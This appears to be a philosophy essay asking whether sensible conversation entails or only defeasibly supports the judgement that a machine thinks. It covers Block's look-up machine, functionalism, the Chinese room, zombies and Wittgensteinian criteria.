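McDermott accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the list could exist, but questions whether we know that a machine with such a list has no thoughts. He begins with an ordinary program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and, if cognitive science is broadly right, thinks as she does. It reads a remark, works out a response using its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge and waits for the next remark. He then changes the program step by step, using exaggerated versions of the methods programmers use to speed up software.

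The program will run for only an hour, and the judge can type only a finite number of things in that time. An optimiser can therefore replace the instruction to read a remark and respond with a huge set of cases, one for each possible remark. Because the remark in each case is fixed, the optimiser can work out the reply in advance and store it. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until it has covered the whole hour of conversation, which leaves a program equivalent to Block's list. The original program had a record that Aunt Bertha's husband is named Herb. The optimised program doesn't need that record, because every reply in which his name should appear already contains it.

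The program's replies stay the same at every step, and McDermott can find no plausible point at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that nobody can rule out that the look-up machine is an optimised mind. He thinks people overlook this because they compare the machine with a clerk searching through a table. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, for instance, say that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up does not fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that they are treating one part of a computer as a person and asking what that person would understand.

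The gradual series is not decisive, since a man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. The steps also move the work of finding replies from the time of the conversation to an earlier time, which could well matter. Someone who makes a multiplication table has to do the multiplying, but the printed table does not multiply when a child reads it. McDermott calls the optimisation mindless, but the optimiser has to work out how the Aunt Bertha program would react to each remark. If that program thinks when it runs, the optimiser may be producing that program's thoughts while writing the list, before the conversation begins.

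Even if McDermott's argument succeeded, it would not show that conversation entails thought, because he argues only that the look-up machine might think, and entailment requires that it must. At most, he has shown that Block's counterexample is less secure than most people assume.

That depends on how good Block's reason is for denying that the machine thinks. Block admits that intuitions about strange creatures are easy to manipulate, but he traces this one to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. He cannot say exactly what richer processing thought requires, though he suggests it may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He doesn't think he has to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

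Block is unsure what he would say if people turned out to work in the same way as the machine. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Block likewise thinks the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against the idea that we search through stored conversations.

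*Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* is mainly about consciousness, perception and physicalism, and the exchanges that Phillips discusses concern imaginary systems other than the look-up machine, but they show what standard Block applies to arguments of this type. Michael Tye claims that a system made of a billion people imitating a brain would not be conscious, and that a person would stay conscious if silicon chips replaced his neurons one by one. Block complains that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point in the chip case, and counts ten variants of the word "plausible". By that standard, the claim that the look-up machine doesn't think needs more support than a strong feeling that it is obvious. The simplicity of the machine's processing is a reason to believe the claim, but it will persuade only people who already accept that how a system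 produces its replies can matter to whether it thinks.

### Whose intelligence it is

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He rejects the general principle that any machine's intelligence belongs to its makers, which would imply that no machine could ever think. If engineers give a machine the means to learn and solve problems, he says, the intelligence it shows will be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents had a lot to do with producing it. The look-up machine's wit belongs to its programmers in a more literal sense. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun for that very conversation.

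But the argument does not depend on the programmers. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with nobody whose intelligence it could reflect. He again relies on the simplicity of the processing.

McDermott uses the point about the programmers against Block. If an actor sits at the other end of the line and types Aunt Bertha's replies, that is plainly cheating. Suppose instead that a vast crowd of actors records a reply to everything the judge might say next, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. If the crowd works two remarks ahead, then three, and so on, it will eventually have recorded the whole tree before the conversation begins. McDermott sees no point at which a longer delay would turn cheating into a fair attempt, so he disqualifies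 any list that people wrote by acting out the conversations.

It is hard to see how this rule helps the behaviourist, though it might be a good one for a contest. A machine gives the same replies, and would have given the same replies to other remarks, whether or not actors wrote the list. If the actors' involvement disqualifies the machine, then the list's history matters as well as the behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't entail thought. McDermott also allows that a list could in principle arise by chance, and his rule doesn't apply to that case.

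### Whether the time limit does the work

The programmers have to know how long the test will last, because a judge who could go on for as long as he liked would eventually come to the end of any finite list. The counterexample may therefore seem to depend on a careless definition. A critic could instead require the capacity to reply sensibly in a conversation of any length.

People do not have that capacity either, since they die. As Block says, few of us could get through a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could get through one that lasted five hundred. The critic may answer that this is an accident of biology. On this view, our ability to understand language has no built-in limit, and we could go on indefinitely if we had unlimited memory, never got bored and never died, whereas a finite list must run out. Block agrees that there is probably a difference. But to describe it, the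 critic has to separate our language ability from our memory, motives and emotions, and so has to talk about mental mechanisms that a behaviourist is not allowed to mention.

The critic could try to avoid this by imagining people who never die but are otherwise unchanged. But their memories might turn out to fill up after two hundred years, because nothing erases them, leaving them unable to converse. They would still have been intelligent before that happened.

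Block also describes machines that never stop. In one, the programmers keep adding to the conversations while the machine runs, recording the new material on tape it has already used. They never see what the judge types, so the machine is still not relaying their answers to his questions. The additions could also appear by chance, without any programmers. If such a machine is possible, the capacity for unlimited sensible conversation is no more logically sufficient for thought than the capacity for an hour of it.

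### What the argument leaves untouched

Block considers the objection that we ordinarily treat the ability to respond well as a criterion of intelligence, so he is giving the word a new meaning when he asks about the machine's insides. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops calling Jones's chess intelligent, without feeling that the meaning of "intelligent" has changed. Block says that our ordinary concept already allows for performances that mislead us.

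He also says that we normally find out whether a system is intelligent by looking at what it can do. A misleading performance is an exception and doesn't make that practice unreasonable. Even if the argument is right, good chess can still be evidence of skill, and good conversation can still be a reason to think that someone is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims only that we would have at least a prima facie reason to think a machine intelligent if it survived repeated questioning by someone who knew that one of the two parties was a machine. The look-up machine is no objection to this, because a prima facie reason can be defeated.

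The woman with twenty years of letters can no longer say that they prove her correspondent thinks, since a list could have produced them. But she can still judge that it thinks, just as she can judge that a wall is red even though a hidden red lamp might be lighting it. If she opened the machine and found the list, that would count against her judgment.

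## Adding internal structure to the condition

Suppose the woman with twenty years of letters opens her correspondent's case and finds no list of stored conversations. Someone who wants the letters to prove that it thinks could propose a stricter condition, that a machine thinks if it can converse sensibly and has the right internal structure. The description of that structure may mention circuits, programs and causes, but still no mental words. Whoever proposes this must say what the right structure is and give a reason to believe that nothing could have it without thinking.

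### Banning stored replies

The smallest addition to the condition is a requirement that the thing does not look up its replies. Anything that meets this requirement and has the capacity to converse sensibly would then count as thinking. This rules out the look-up machine, but gives us no reason to believe that machine was the only counterexample.

Block has another candidate, an imagined body that looks and acts like a person's but has a network of tiny people, or homunculi, operating it from inside. They set out to imitate how a person's mental states affect one another, and they need no stored conversations to do it. Block thinks their presence gives us grounds for arguing that the whole has no mind. Anyone who agrees must also write a ban on homunculi into the condition, and cannot tell when the list of bans is complete.

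It is also unclear how much looking up the condition should rule out. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines a man called Blocky whose brain is ordinary except that a huge set of spreadsheets does the work of his visual cortex. Few people would conclude that Blocky cannot think. If the condition rules out all looking up, he fails to meet it, and so perhaps does anyone who says "Fine, thanks" out of habit. If it rules out only machines that look up everything, a machine could meet it by working out one reply in a thousand and looking up the rest.

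### Psychologism and the missing ingredient

Block's own doctrine, psychologism, is more general than the ban. It is the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore match in everything they do and would do, even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all.

Block doesn't require thinkers to process information as we do. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and that psychologists from both planets then find that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For example, one species might reason directly in its spoken language, while the other first translates everything into a code that makes logical relations plain. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Psychologism requires only that there be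 at least one kind of processing whose results don't count as intelligent behaviour. It therefore makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing, but doesn't specify which kinds of processing would be enough.

Other philosophers have tried to say what the look-up machine lacks. Pelczar, who thinks it lacks nothing that thought requires, replies to several of them. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that it lacks adaptiveness. What a person would say on Tuesday depends on what she has thought since Monday, whereas the machine had all its responses from the start, and only its place in the list changes. Pelczar answers that its place in the list depends on everything that has happened to it, so its later responses depend on its earlier states too. He also imagines a demon who has a notebook listing every state Pelczar's brain could be in, and who consults it to move the brain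 from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks he would still have all his beliefs. Even if so, his brain would still have a human brain's structure at every moment, and a critic could say that this structure preserves the beliefs.

Another proposal is that thought requires efficiency. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow explosively. If the number of steps in a procedure doubles with each extra digit of input, a hundred digits take 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. If the number of steps grows only as the square of the input's length, the same input takes 10,000 steps, or a hundred-millionth of a second. The look-up machine's search grows explosively. Jens Kipper similarly proposes that a system is intelligent to the extent that it relies on data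 compression, the packing of information into shorter signals.

Pelczar replies that efficiency and compression only save resources, and that a wasteful thinker is still a thinker. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than lizards to maintain a workable temperature, but they still regulate it. If we met beings whose brains did the same work as ours more efficiently, we would not conclude that we had never been intelligent.

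This seems right as a reply to anyone who claims that efficiency is part of what "think" means. It is less convincing against someone who values compression because compressing requires finding patterns. But then finding patterns is the missing requirement, and anyone who defends this view has to say how much pattern-finding, and what kind, would guarantee thought.

### Functional organisation

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of how it relates to inputs, outputs and other states, not because a special mechanism produces it. Putnam calls a robot psychologically isomorphic to us if the simplest and most revealing psychological analysis of its behaviour uses the same states and laws as the analysis of ours, whatever either is built from. The organisation has to be rich. The engineer Claude Shannon built mechanical mice to model a theory of conditioning, and Putnam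 remarks that nobody would call them conscious. The robot also has to be able to learn. Seventeen years before Block's article, Putnam noted that a robot whose brain was just a library of prepared routines could never learn anything its programmer did not know, so it would not be isomorphic to a human being.

Analytic functionalists, such as David Lewis and David Armstrong, believe that the right organisation is sufficient for a mental life solely because of what mental terms mean. Armstrong held that the concept of a mental state is the concept of whatever in a person is caused by certain stimuli and in turn causes certain responses. He thought the concept of poison was similar. If someone agreed that small amounts of a powder kill whoever swallows it, but asked whether it was really poisonous, we would doubt that he understood the word. On Armstrong's view, someone who agreed that a machine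 has a state with all the causes and effects of a belief, but asked whether the state was really a belief, would be making the same kind of mistake.

Lewis showed how to state these causes and effects without mental words, by a method called Ramsification after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. As McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, explain, the result contains only physical terms and "topic-neutral" ones such as "cause" and "part", which a speaker can use whatever he thinks minds are. A toy version goes like this:

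1. Collect the platitudes about the mind that ordinary speakers accept. For example, someone who faces a sign giving the library's closing time usually comes to believe that it closes at six, and someone who believes this and wants a book usually sets off before six.
2. Join the platitudes into one sentence, T(b, w), in which b names the belief and w the want.
3. Replace the names with variables, which gives ∃x∃y T(x, y). In words, there are states x and y such that light from the sign usually causes x, and x and y together usually cause the person to set off before six.
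4. Define the belief as whatever state takes the place of x, and the want as whatever state takes the place of y.

The real sentence would have a vast number of clauses. If a machine has states that make the sentence true, it has beliefs and wants by definition.

The argument resembles the behaviourist's, but the description can now mention states inside the machine. McLaughlin and Rose point out that, for an analytic functionalist, two beings could have the same dispositions to outward behaviour and differ in functional organisation. So he can perhaps agree with Block about the look-up machine. The only internal state that matters in that machine is its current place in the list, so it is hard to find one state that plays the part of the belief and another that plays the part of the want. Pelczar, though, reads Lewis and Armstrong as caring only about how the brain's inputs lead to its outputs,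 on which reading the look-up machine has beliefs. Whether an analytic functionalist should say it has beliefs depends on how much our platitudes imply about what happens between input and output.

The details of the definition are hard to get right. Pelczar adapts a case from Lewis in which surgeons reconnect a sane man's brain to his body so that his movements become those of a madman. The brain has not changed, so he is presumably still sane. But if a mental state is whatever has the power to produce certain behaviour, as Armstrong thought, the man's brain had the states of a madman all along, since it needed only different connections to produce mad behaviour. Lewis solves this by asking what such a brain state normally does in its owner's population.

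Pelczar objects that atoms might come together by chance to form a paralysed man with a brain exactly like yours. The man would be the only member of his population, and none of his brain states would normally produce any behaviour in that population, so Lewis would have to say that he has no thoughts. A prototype machine might also be the only one of its kind, so anyone who applied Lewis's definition to machines would need to answer this objection.

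A more basic doubt is whether the guarantee comes from meaning. Pelczar accepts that beliefs typically cause the behaviour we take as evidence of them, but he denies that this is necessarily true or knowable without observation. Putnam's objections to defining mental words by a theory also apply here. He asks whether an isomorphic robot named Oscar would be conscious, using "conscious" broadly to include having thoughts. He finds no rule of English that a speaker would break by either saying or denying that Oscar is conscious.

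Putnam then imagines robots like Oscar who build robots of their own and wonder whether their creations have sensations. Their philosophers know the full physical and psychological description of these creations, and Putnam thinks we would see no reason to believe that a further fact was hidden from them. He thinks we are in the same position with Oscar, so the question of whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. If Putnam is right, Oscar's organisation does not entail that Oscar thinks, because an entailment would have made the sentence true without any decision.

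### The Chinese room

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980 against the idea that the right program is enough for thought. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

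Searle's Chinese room argument is about thought, because understanding a question is something a thinker does. Searle does not need to claim that the room lacks experiences. Banning stored replies does not answer him, since the rulebook may be as complicated as any program, with instructions for keeping and revising notes.

Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, doing the job of a processor, and that the whole system, with its rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

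The functionalist can reply that one head might contain two thinkers. Pelczar gives a case where your brain, unchanged, sits between two devices. One turns signals from the senses of a body like that of the Hong Kong actor Jackie Chan into signals for your brain, and the other turns your brain's output into signals for that body's muscles. Together the devices respond to the body exactly as Chan's brain would. Pelczar says there are two thinkers in this case. One is you, thoroughly deceived about whose body you have. The other has a mind like Chan's, knows Chinese, and has your brain as part of its internal wiring.

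The case shows that Searle cannot argue directly from "the man does not understand" to "nothing here understands". It does not show that anything else does understand, because only someone who already accepts functionalism about thought has to agree that there is a second thinker. So the Chinese room does not refute the functionalist, but it makes it less plausible that his condition is sufficient by meaning alone, because people who know what "understand" means can hear the whole description and disagree about whether the word applies. The functionalist can reply that they have overlooked a consequence of what they mean, as geometry students often do, but he then has to prove that the consequence follows.

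### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a conscious creature that has no conscious experience. Tim Crane sets out the argument from zombies in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*. Its target there is physicalism, the view that mental states are nothing over and above states of the brain:

1. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.
2. Zombies are conceivable.
3. So zombies are possible.
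4. So physicalism is false.

The argument also applies to functionalism about consciousness, because a copy of someone's whole brain has the same functional organisation as the original. If the copy could lack experiences, that organisation does not entail them.

The weak point is the step from the second claim to the third. Crane defends it by arguing that imagining something is evidence that it is possible, much as seeing something is evidence that it is real. But this evidence can mislead. A man may think he can imagine being his own brother when he has only imagined himself living a life like his brother's. A physicalist can therefore reply that the zombie story contains a hidden incoherence, or grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Crane thinks the first reply is better, though he finds no incoherence himself. An analytic functionalist about consciousness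 has to give the first reply, because if the meaning of "conscious" guaranteed that anything with the right organisation was conscious, a zombie would be a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor.

None of this directly affects thought. Your zombie copy would answer letters, correct its mistakes and work out when to leave for the library. Pelczar defines cognitive properties as the mental properties you share with it, and says that some zombies would be more intelligent than others and that some would like tofu. Crane's zombie has no conscious thoughts, but he allows that it might have unconscious mental states. To use zombies against functionalism about thought, a critic would have to either argue that nothing thinks without being conscious or conceive of a copy that lacks even unconscious beliefs. It is much harder to say what that copy would be missing.

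### Guarantees that we discover

A structure might guarantee thought in every possible world even if we could not learn this from the meaning of "think". The standard comparison is with water, which chemists discovered is H<sub>2</sub>O. If they are the same stuff, there could not be a glass of H<sub>2</sub>O that was not a glass of water, just as George Orwell could not have been in a room without Eric Blair, since they were the same man. But people used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and they could not have worked out the formula by reflecting on what they meant.

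Thinking might similarly turn out to be a certain kind of processing. Anything with that processing would then have to think, however unusual the circumstances. But the processing would not be logically sufficient for thought, because this necessity would not come from what the terms mean. Someone who denied that a machine with this processing thinks would be ignorant of a fact, like someone who denies that H<sub>2</sub>O is water, but would not have misunderstood a word.

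An observer could not use such a guarantee until someone had established the theory. If a traveller in 1600 had learned that the liquid in a flask was H<sub>2</sub>O, this would not have helped him decide whether it was water. The chemists who later discovered water's composition had to begin with samples that they already took to be water because of how they looked, tasted and behaved. In the same way, psychologists who wanted to find out what thinking is would have to begin with creatures that they already judged to think, though they could correct some of those judgements later.

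The comparison may also fail because of a problem that Putnam raises about sensations, which applies equally to thought. Suppose that whenever people have a certain sensation their brains are in state P<sub>1</sub>, and that a robot in the corresponding condition is in a different physical state, P<sub>2</sub>. The sensation might be P<sub>1</sub>, in which case the robot lacks it, or it might be the state of being in either P<sub>1</sub> or P<sub>2</sub>, in which case the robot has it. Putnam complains that those who identify sensations with brain states have told him nothing to help him decide. Examining more people will not help either, since both identifications give the same results for people.

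Block's Martians raise the same problem at the level of processing. If "intelligent" applies only to things that process information as we do, the Martians are not intelligent. Block considers a critic who objects that we would lack what the Martians call "shmintelligence", and who asks why our word should take priority over theirs. Block answers that he never relied merely on his machine being different from us. But if we count the Martians as thinkers, whatever thinkers have in common must be more abstract than human processing, and nobody has yet established what it is.

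### Recent claims of sufficiency

To explain what thinkers have in common, Pelczar identifies a brain's cognitive properties with the states of its input and output elements (sensory and motor neurons, in people) together with the way its outputs depend on its earlier inputs. At any moment, each possible input makes some output highly probable. On his view, a machine with the same pattern of probabilities and the same input and output states as your brain would share all your beliefs and desires, whatever its internal wiring, even if it used a look-up table.

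His main argument is causal. Our cognitive properties are the immediate causes of the behaviour we take as evidence of a mind. The immediate causes of that behaviour are the brain's input-output properties, so these are our cognitive properties. He adds an evolutionary argument that natural selection favours one kind of wiring over another chiefly for its effects on behaviour, and that brains evolved for cognition.

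The causal argument depends mainly on the claim that beliefs are immediate causes of behaviour. Nearly everyone agrees that beliefs help to cause behaviour, but a belief might be a state of the wiring that gives the brain its input-output properties, which would make it a less immediate cause. The evolutionary argument has a similar gap, since thinking might partly consist in how a brain does its job. Pelczar admits that both objections are open but replies that nobody has given a good reason to think the wiring matters. This is a fair challenge, but someone who finds it obvious that a look-up table does not think will feel that they have already given a good reason.

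If Pelczar is right, the guarantee for thought, like the one for water, holds because two descriptions pick out the same property. He denies that we can know this from the meanings of the words. For consciousness he claims only nomic sufficiency. He imagines switching Blocky back and forth between the spreadsheets and a natural visual cortex. Blocky's input-output properties stay the same, so on Pelczar's view his beliefs do too, and Blocky never believes that his experience has changed. Pelczar thinks the laws of nature rule out Blocky's missing such a dramatic change, so he concludes that none occurs. This argument depends on his account of belief, so anyone who rejects that account can also reject the conclusion.

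Other defenders make a claim weaker than entailment. McLaughlin and Rose quote Daniel Dennett's claim that organisms exactly alike in behaviour are necessarily alike in psychology, and they take his "necessarily" to mean that the laws of nature require it. They report that Stuart Shieber concedes Block's point about meaning but thinks that passing Turing's test may still be nomically sufficient for intelligence. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that existing language models are cognitive agents. According to Pelczar, they do not say which of a model's properties are cognitive, so their conclusion does not commit them to any particular sufficient condition.

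McLaughlin and Rose reject nomic sufficiency for consciousness. They think engineers may soon build silicon robots that behave exactly like newborn babies or koalas, and that these robots would feel nothing. They give little argument for this and admit that a proper argument would take them much further. They do not extend the claim to intelligence, because they think a thing's material could matter to feeling in a way that it does not matter to thought. They also take no stand on whether analytic functionalism is true of beliefs and desires.

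Even on Pelczar's account, which is among the most generous to machines, a conversation cannot establish that a machine meets the sufficient condition. He calls behaviour defeasible evidence of dispositions, and dispositions defeasible evidence of thought. For example, an atheist playing a believer on stage may pray convincingly, but his prayers are poor evidence of what he would say at home.

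## How a criterion can support a judgement without entailing it

Groaning is a reason to say that a man is in pain, although he may be acting. Some philosophers similarly hold that sensible conversation justifies the judgement that something thinks, because of what "thinks" means, even though the judgement may be false. Most of them took the idea from Wittgenstein. Hertzberg reports that criteria were central to discussion of Wittgenstein's work for about thirty years, beginning with Norman Malcolm's 1954 review of the *Philosophical Investigations*, and that interest faded quickly after the early 1980s.

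### Wittgenstein on criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein's angina example in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, makes the difference between criteria and symptoms look sharp. But he adds that people can seldom say which of the signs they go by is the defining one without making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases well without making that decision.

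In remark 354 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein uses rain as an example. Experience teaches us that it rains when the barometer falls, and also that it rains when we feel wet and cold. Since the feelings can deceive us, someone may conclude that they are just another symptom. Wittgenstein answers that this conclusion overlooks the definition that makes the false appearance an appearance of rain.

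A ground for applying a word can be part of the word's meaning and still mislead us. Suppose a woman in her garden feels drops on her arm, hears pattering on the leaves and says that it is raining, then sees that the water is coming from her neighbour's hose. What she felt and heard was a false appearance of rain. If her barometer falls and the day stays dry, she has had only a bad forecast. A child can know what "rain" means without having heard of barometers, but not without seeing a connection between the word and falling drops.

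*Anti-realist Semantics* uses this remark as evidence that Wittgenstein's criteria generally justify a statement without making it true. Anyone can observe these criteria, and a statement usually has several. Remark 580, that an inner process needs outward criteria, does not specify how strongly a criterion must support a judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its meaning as unclear. *Characteristics of criteria* (1990) proposes a test for distinguishing criteria from ordinary evidence: X is a criterion for Y only if nobody can learn the full meaning of "Y" without grasping its connection with X.

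### Malcolm and Albritton on circumstances

In his 1954 review, Malcolm asked whether a description of a man's pain behaviour logically implies that he is in pain. He thought Wittgenstein's answer was clearly no, because such behaviour is a criterion of pain only in certain circumstances. A man who writhes on the floor may be rehearsing a play, or a hypnotist may have told him to act as if he were in pain.

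Malcolm also described how one criterion can grow out of another. At first, a child cries when he hurts himself. Adults teach him to say that he is in pain, and they see him use the words when he has cut or burned himself. After that, his saying so can be enough for them to judge that he is in pain, even when he shows no other sign. His words have become a criterion too, but only because they once accompanied crying and injuries.

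*Characteristics of criteria* treats being a criterion as a relation between behaviour and a state. On this view, writhing is always a criterion of pain, but the fact that the man is rehearsing a play defeats it. Alternatively, the relation also includes the circumstances, and writhing on stage was never a criterion of pain. On both views, someone who learns about the play can no longer judge that the man is in pain. The choice between them matters more for someone who does not know about the play, and John McDowell's objection to defeasible criteria concerns what such a person can know.

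Rogers Albritton argued in a 1959 article on Wittgenstein's use of "criterion" that a man's behaving in a certain way in certain circumstances cannot entail that he has toothache, but can entail that anyone aware of it is justified in saying that he does, unless there is a special reason to say something more guarded. A man who behaves this way without having toothache is therefore no counterexample, provided that the people who saw him were justified in what they said. Albritton added a postscript when the article was reprinted in 1966. Wright says that rereading it helped to cause his own doubts about whether a ground that admits exceptions can be a necessarily good one, though he hesitates to attribute those doubts to Albritton.

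### Hart on contracts

The law offers a clear example of a judgement with built-in exceptions. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, says that H. L. A. Hart's paper "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" contains perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility and introduces the term in its technical sense. In the paper, which he gave in 1949, Hart pointed out that a student of English law who has learned that a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and usually something given in return does not yet understand what a contract is. She also has to learn what can follow the word "unless". There is a valid contract unless, for example, one party lied about the goods, threatened the other, or was insane or very drunk, and these defences have little in common.

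Lawyers sometimes replace the defences with a positive requirement, that the parties' consent must be "true, full and free". This phrase refers to all the defences at once, and someone who had never heard of them would not know what it required. Hart thought it misleading if it suggests something else that every claimant has to prove.

We can treat "thinks" in the same way. The woman's correspondent has answered her letters sensibly for twenty years, so it thinks, unless a hidden clerk typed the letters or something similar is true. Someone who rejects the judgement has to give a reason to believe that there is such a circumstance. Saying that there might be one is not enough, just as a man cannot escape a debt by pointing out that some contracts are fraudulent. When a critic demands that the machine "really" understand what it writes, he may be asking only that nothing be true that would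 make us take the judgement back, not that the machine have some further ingredient.

The comparison has a limit. In English law a contract obtained by fraud generally stays in force unless the deceived party chooses to end it. But if a hidden clerk wrote the letters, that remains true even if nobody ever catches him. So with thought we have to ask both whether a judgement was justified and whether it was true, and a procedure for resolving disputes can settle only the first question.

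Hart later disavowed the paper. Much of the criticism concerned a different claim in it, that saying "He did it" is mainly a way of holding someone responsible, not of describing what happened. One can reject that claim and still accept the observation about contracts. Loui complains that people use the paper's troubled history as an excuse for dismissing defeasibility.

Exceptions also require more than one criterion. Beran (2014), in *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test*, warns that if conversation were the only criterion of thought, it would amount to the same thing as thought, and nothing else could show that a conversation was misleading. Beran illustrates how our words depend on one another with a parrot that utters whole sentences, some of which seem to follow on from one another. We would call this storytelling only if it made sense to ask the bird to sum up the plot or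 retell one part in more detail. Since it doesn't, we also become less willing to say that the parrot speaks as people do.

### The structure of the support

Let P be a ground, such as the groaning, and let Q be a judgement, such as that the man is in pain. If P is a criterion that admits exceptions, then:

1. The meaning of Q makes P a reason for judging that Q.
2. P does not entail Q.
3. There is some further fact D such that P and D together are not a reason for judging that Q.
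4. If D turns out not to hold, or another fact cancels its effect, P is again a reason for judging that Q.

Suppose a stagehand hears groans and then remembers that the cast is rehearsing a death scene. He no longer has a reason to think that anyone is in pain. He regains that reason if he has mixed up the days and there is no rehearsal. He also regains it if the rehearsal is going on but the groaning actor has just fallen through a trapdoor. In that case the defeater, that the cast is rehearsing a death scene, is still true, but the actor's fall defeats it.

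| Judgement | Ground | Defeater | Fact that restores the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a valid contract. | One party made an offer and the other accepted and paid. | The seller lied about the goods. | The buyer knew the truth when he signed. |
| The man is in pain. | He is groaning. | He is rehearsing a death scene. | He has just fallen through a trapdoor. |
| The machine thinks. | It has sent sensible letters for twenty years. | A clerk typed the letters. | The clerk only copied what the machine had printed. |

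Entailment is different, because adding information cannot undo it. If P entails Q, then Q holds in every possible situation in which P holds, including those in which D also holds. In symbols, if P ⊨ Q then P & D ⊨ Q, whatever D is. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If P entails Q, new information can shake the judgement that Q only by making someone doubt P, but the stagehand has no doubt that he heard groans.

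*Anti-realist Semantics* contains a more exact formula. If someone has verified P, and has no information that counts against Q or that would explain P without supposing Q, then it is reasonable for him to believe Q. P is a criterion for Q if this conditional is true and not contingent. To exclude trivial cases, Wright also requires that people be able to find out whether P holds and to understand P without already understanding Q.

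Conversation might not meet that last requirement. If Block is right to doubt that anyone can define a sensible reply without mental words, nobody can describe the ground in the way the formula requires. Wright's account allows for grounds that people can teach only by showing examples. He identifies the conventional ones by what a learner has to know. A teacher might show a student the characteristic movements of someone with mercury poisoning, but the student does not fully understand the diagnosis unless he has some idea how doctors could investigate whether those movements are a reason to make it, and could discover that they are not. If someone can fully understand a judgement without any such idea about its ground, the ground supports the judgement by convention. Sensible conversation could be a ground of this kind, which we recognise from examples and cannot define.

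### Whether the exceptions can be listed

Suppose someone listed all the exceptions, D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>n</sub>, in non-mental terms. The condition that P holds and none of D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>n</sub> does would then entail Q, so it would be a logically sufficient criterion. If the list of exceptions has no end, no condition written in this way will be sufficient.

A criterion P, together with the absence of every exception on a list, entails a judgement Q only if the list includes every circumstance in which P holds and Q does not. Some of these circumstances may not be defeaters, that is, circumstances that would make a speaker withdraw the judgement. Suppose a man groans and feels nothing, but nobody could discover any fact about him that would count as an exception. If this is possible, even a complete list of defeaters would not give us an entailment. A follower of Wittgenstein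 may reply that the description makes no sense, because we have no idea what it would be for such a man to feel nothing. Someone who thinks that pain is a fact beyond all our grounds for ascribing it will find the description easy to understand.

Malcolm thought the list of exceptions could not be completed. We can mention rehearsals and hypnosis, but the exceptions are indefinite in number, so no conditions entail that a man is in pain. He did not think this should leave us in constant doubt, since the mere possibility of an exception is no reason to suspect one. His examples also use mental terms. To rehearse a scene is to pretend on purpose, and anyone who tries to describe pretending without mental words runs into the same kind of circularity that Putnam found in behaviourist definitions of knowing.

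Michael Scriven, who published "The Logic of Criteria" in 1959, returned to the subject in *Probative Inference* (2009). He argues that many common nouns stand for cluster concepts, each defined by an indeterminate number of criteria, some of which count for more than others. We infer that something is an apple because it meets several of the most important criteria for being one. Scriven writes this kind of inference with a double line under the premises, to show that the person making it does not intend it as a deduction. It would become a deduction if the premises included all the criteria and we knew that there were no others.

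He also describes what happens when someone challenges such an inference. A birdwatcher identifies a swallow from its white rump, short tail, pointed wings and low swoop. A critic objects that two eagles have the same features. The birdwatcher answers that he was also taking into account the bird's size, the place and the time of year. People usually deal with exceptions this way. They add a condition when somebody produces a case that calls for it, and they say, often truthfully, that they had it in mind all along. But this gives us no reason to think that the list of conditions is now complete.

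The best argument for a finite list is that people learn the word "thinks" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. Most people who hear about Block's look-up machine say that it does not think, although nobody taught them what to say about it. They may be following a rule that they could state if they tried hard enough, but agreement doesn't require such a rule. As Scriven says, we recognise our friends in a crowd although we could not describe them well enough for a stranger to pick them out. And the obvious rule, that conversation shows thought unless something other than thought produced it, uses the word it was supposed to explain.

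#### The encyclopedia's reading of remark 580

On the encyclopedia's reading of Wittgenstein's remark, an ascription is justified only if behaviour, perhaps with other non-mental truths, entails it. This suggests that such truths could entail the ascription in each case without anyone drawing up a single list for all cases, because the other truths may vary. Similarly, no one can list every arrangement of grains that makes a heap of sand, but whether something is a heap may still depend only on its grains and how they are arranged.

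The exceptions to a criterion might be too various to list even if the complete non-mental facts about a machine settled whether it thinks. Malcolm's and Scriven's arguments do not rule this out. Ordinary speakers would still have to rely on grounds that admit exceptions, because they never know the complete facts.

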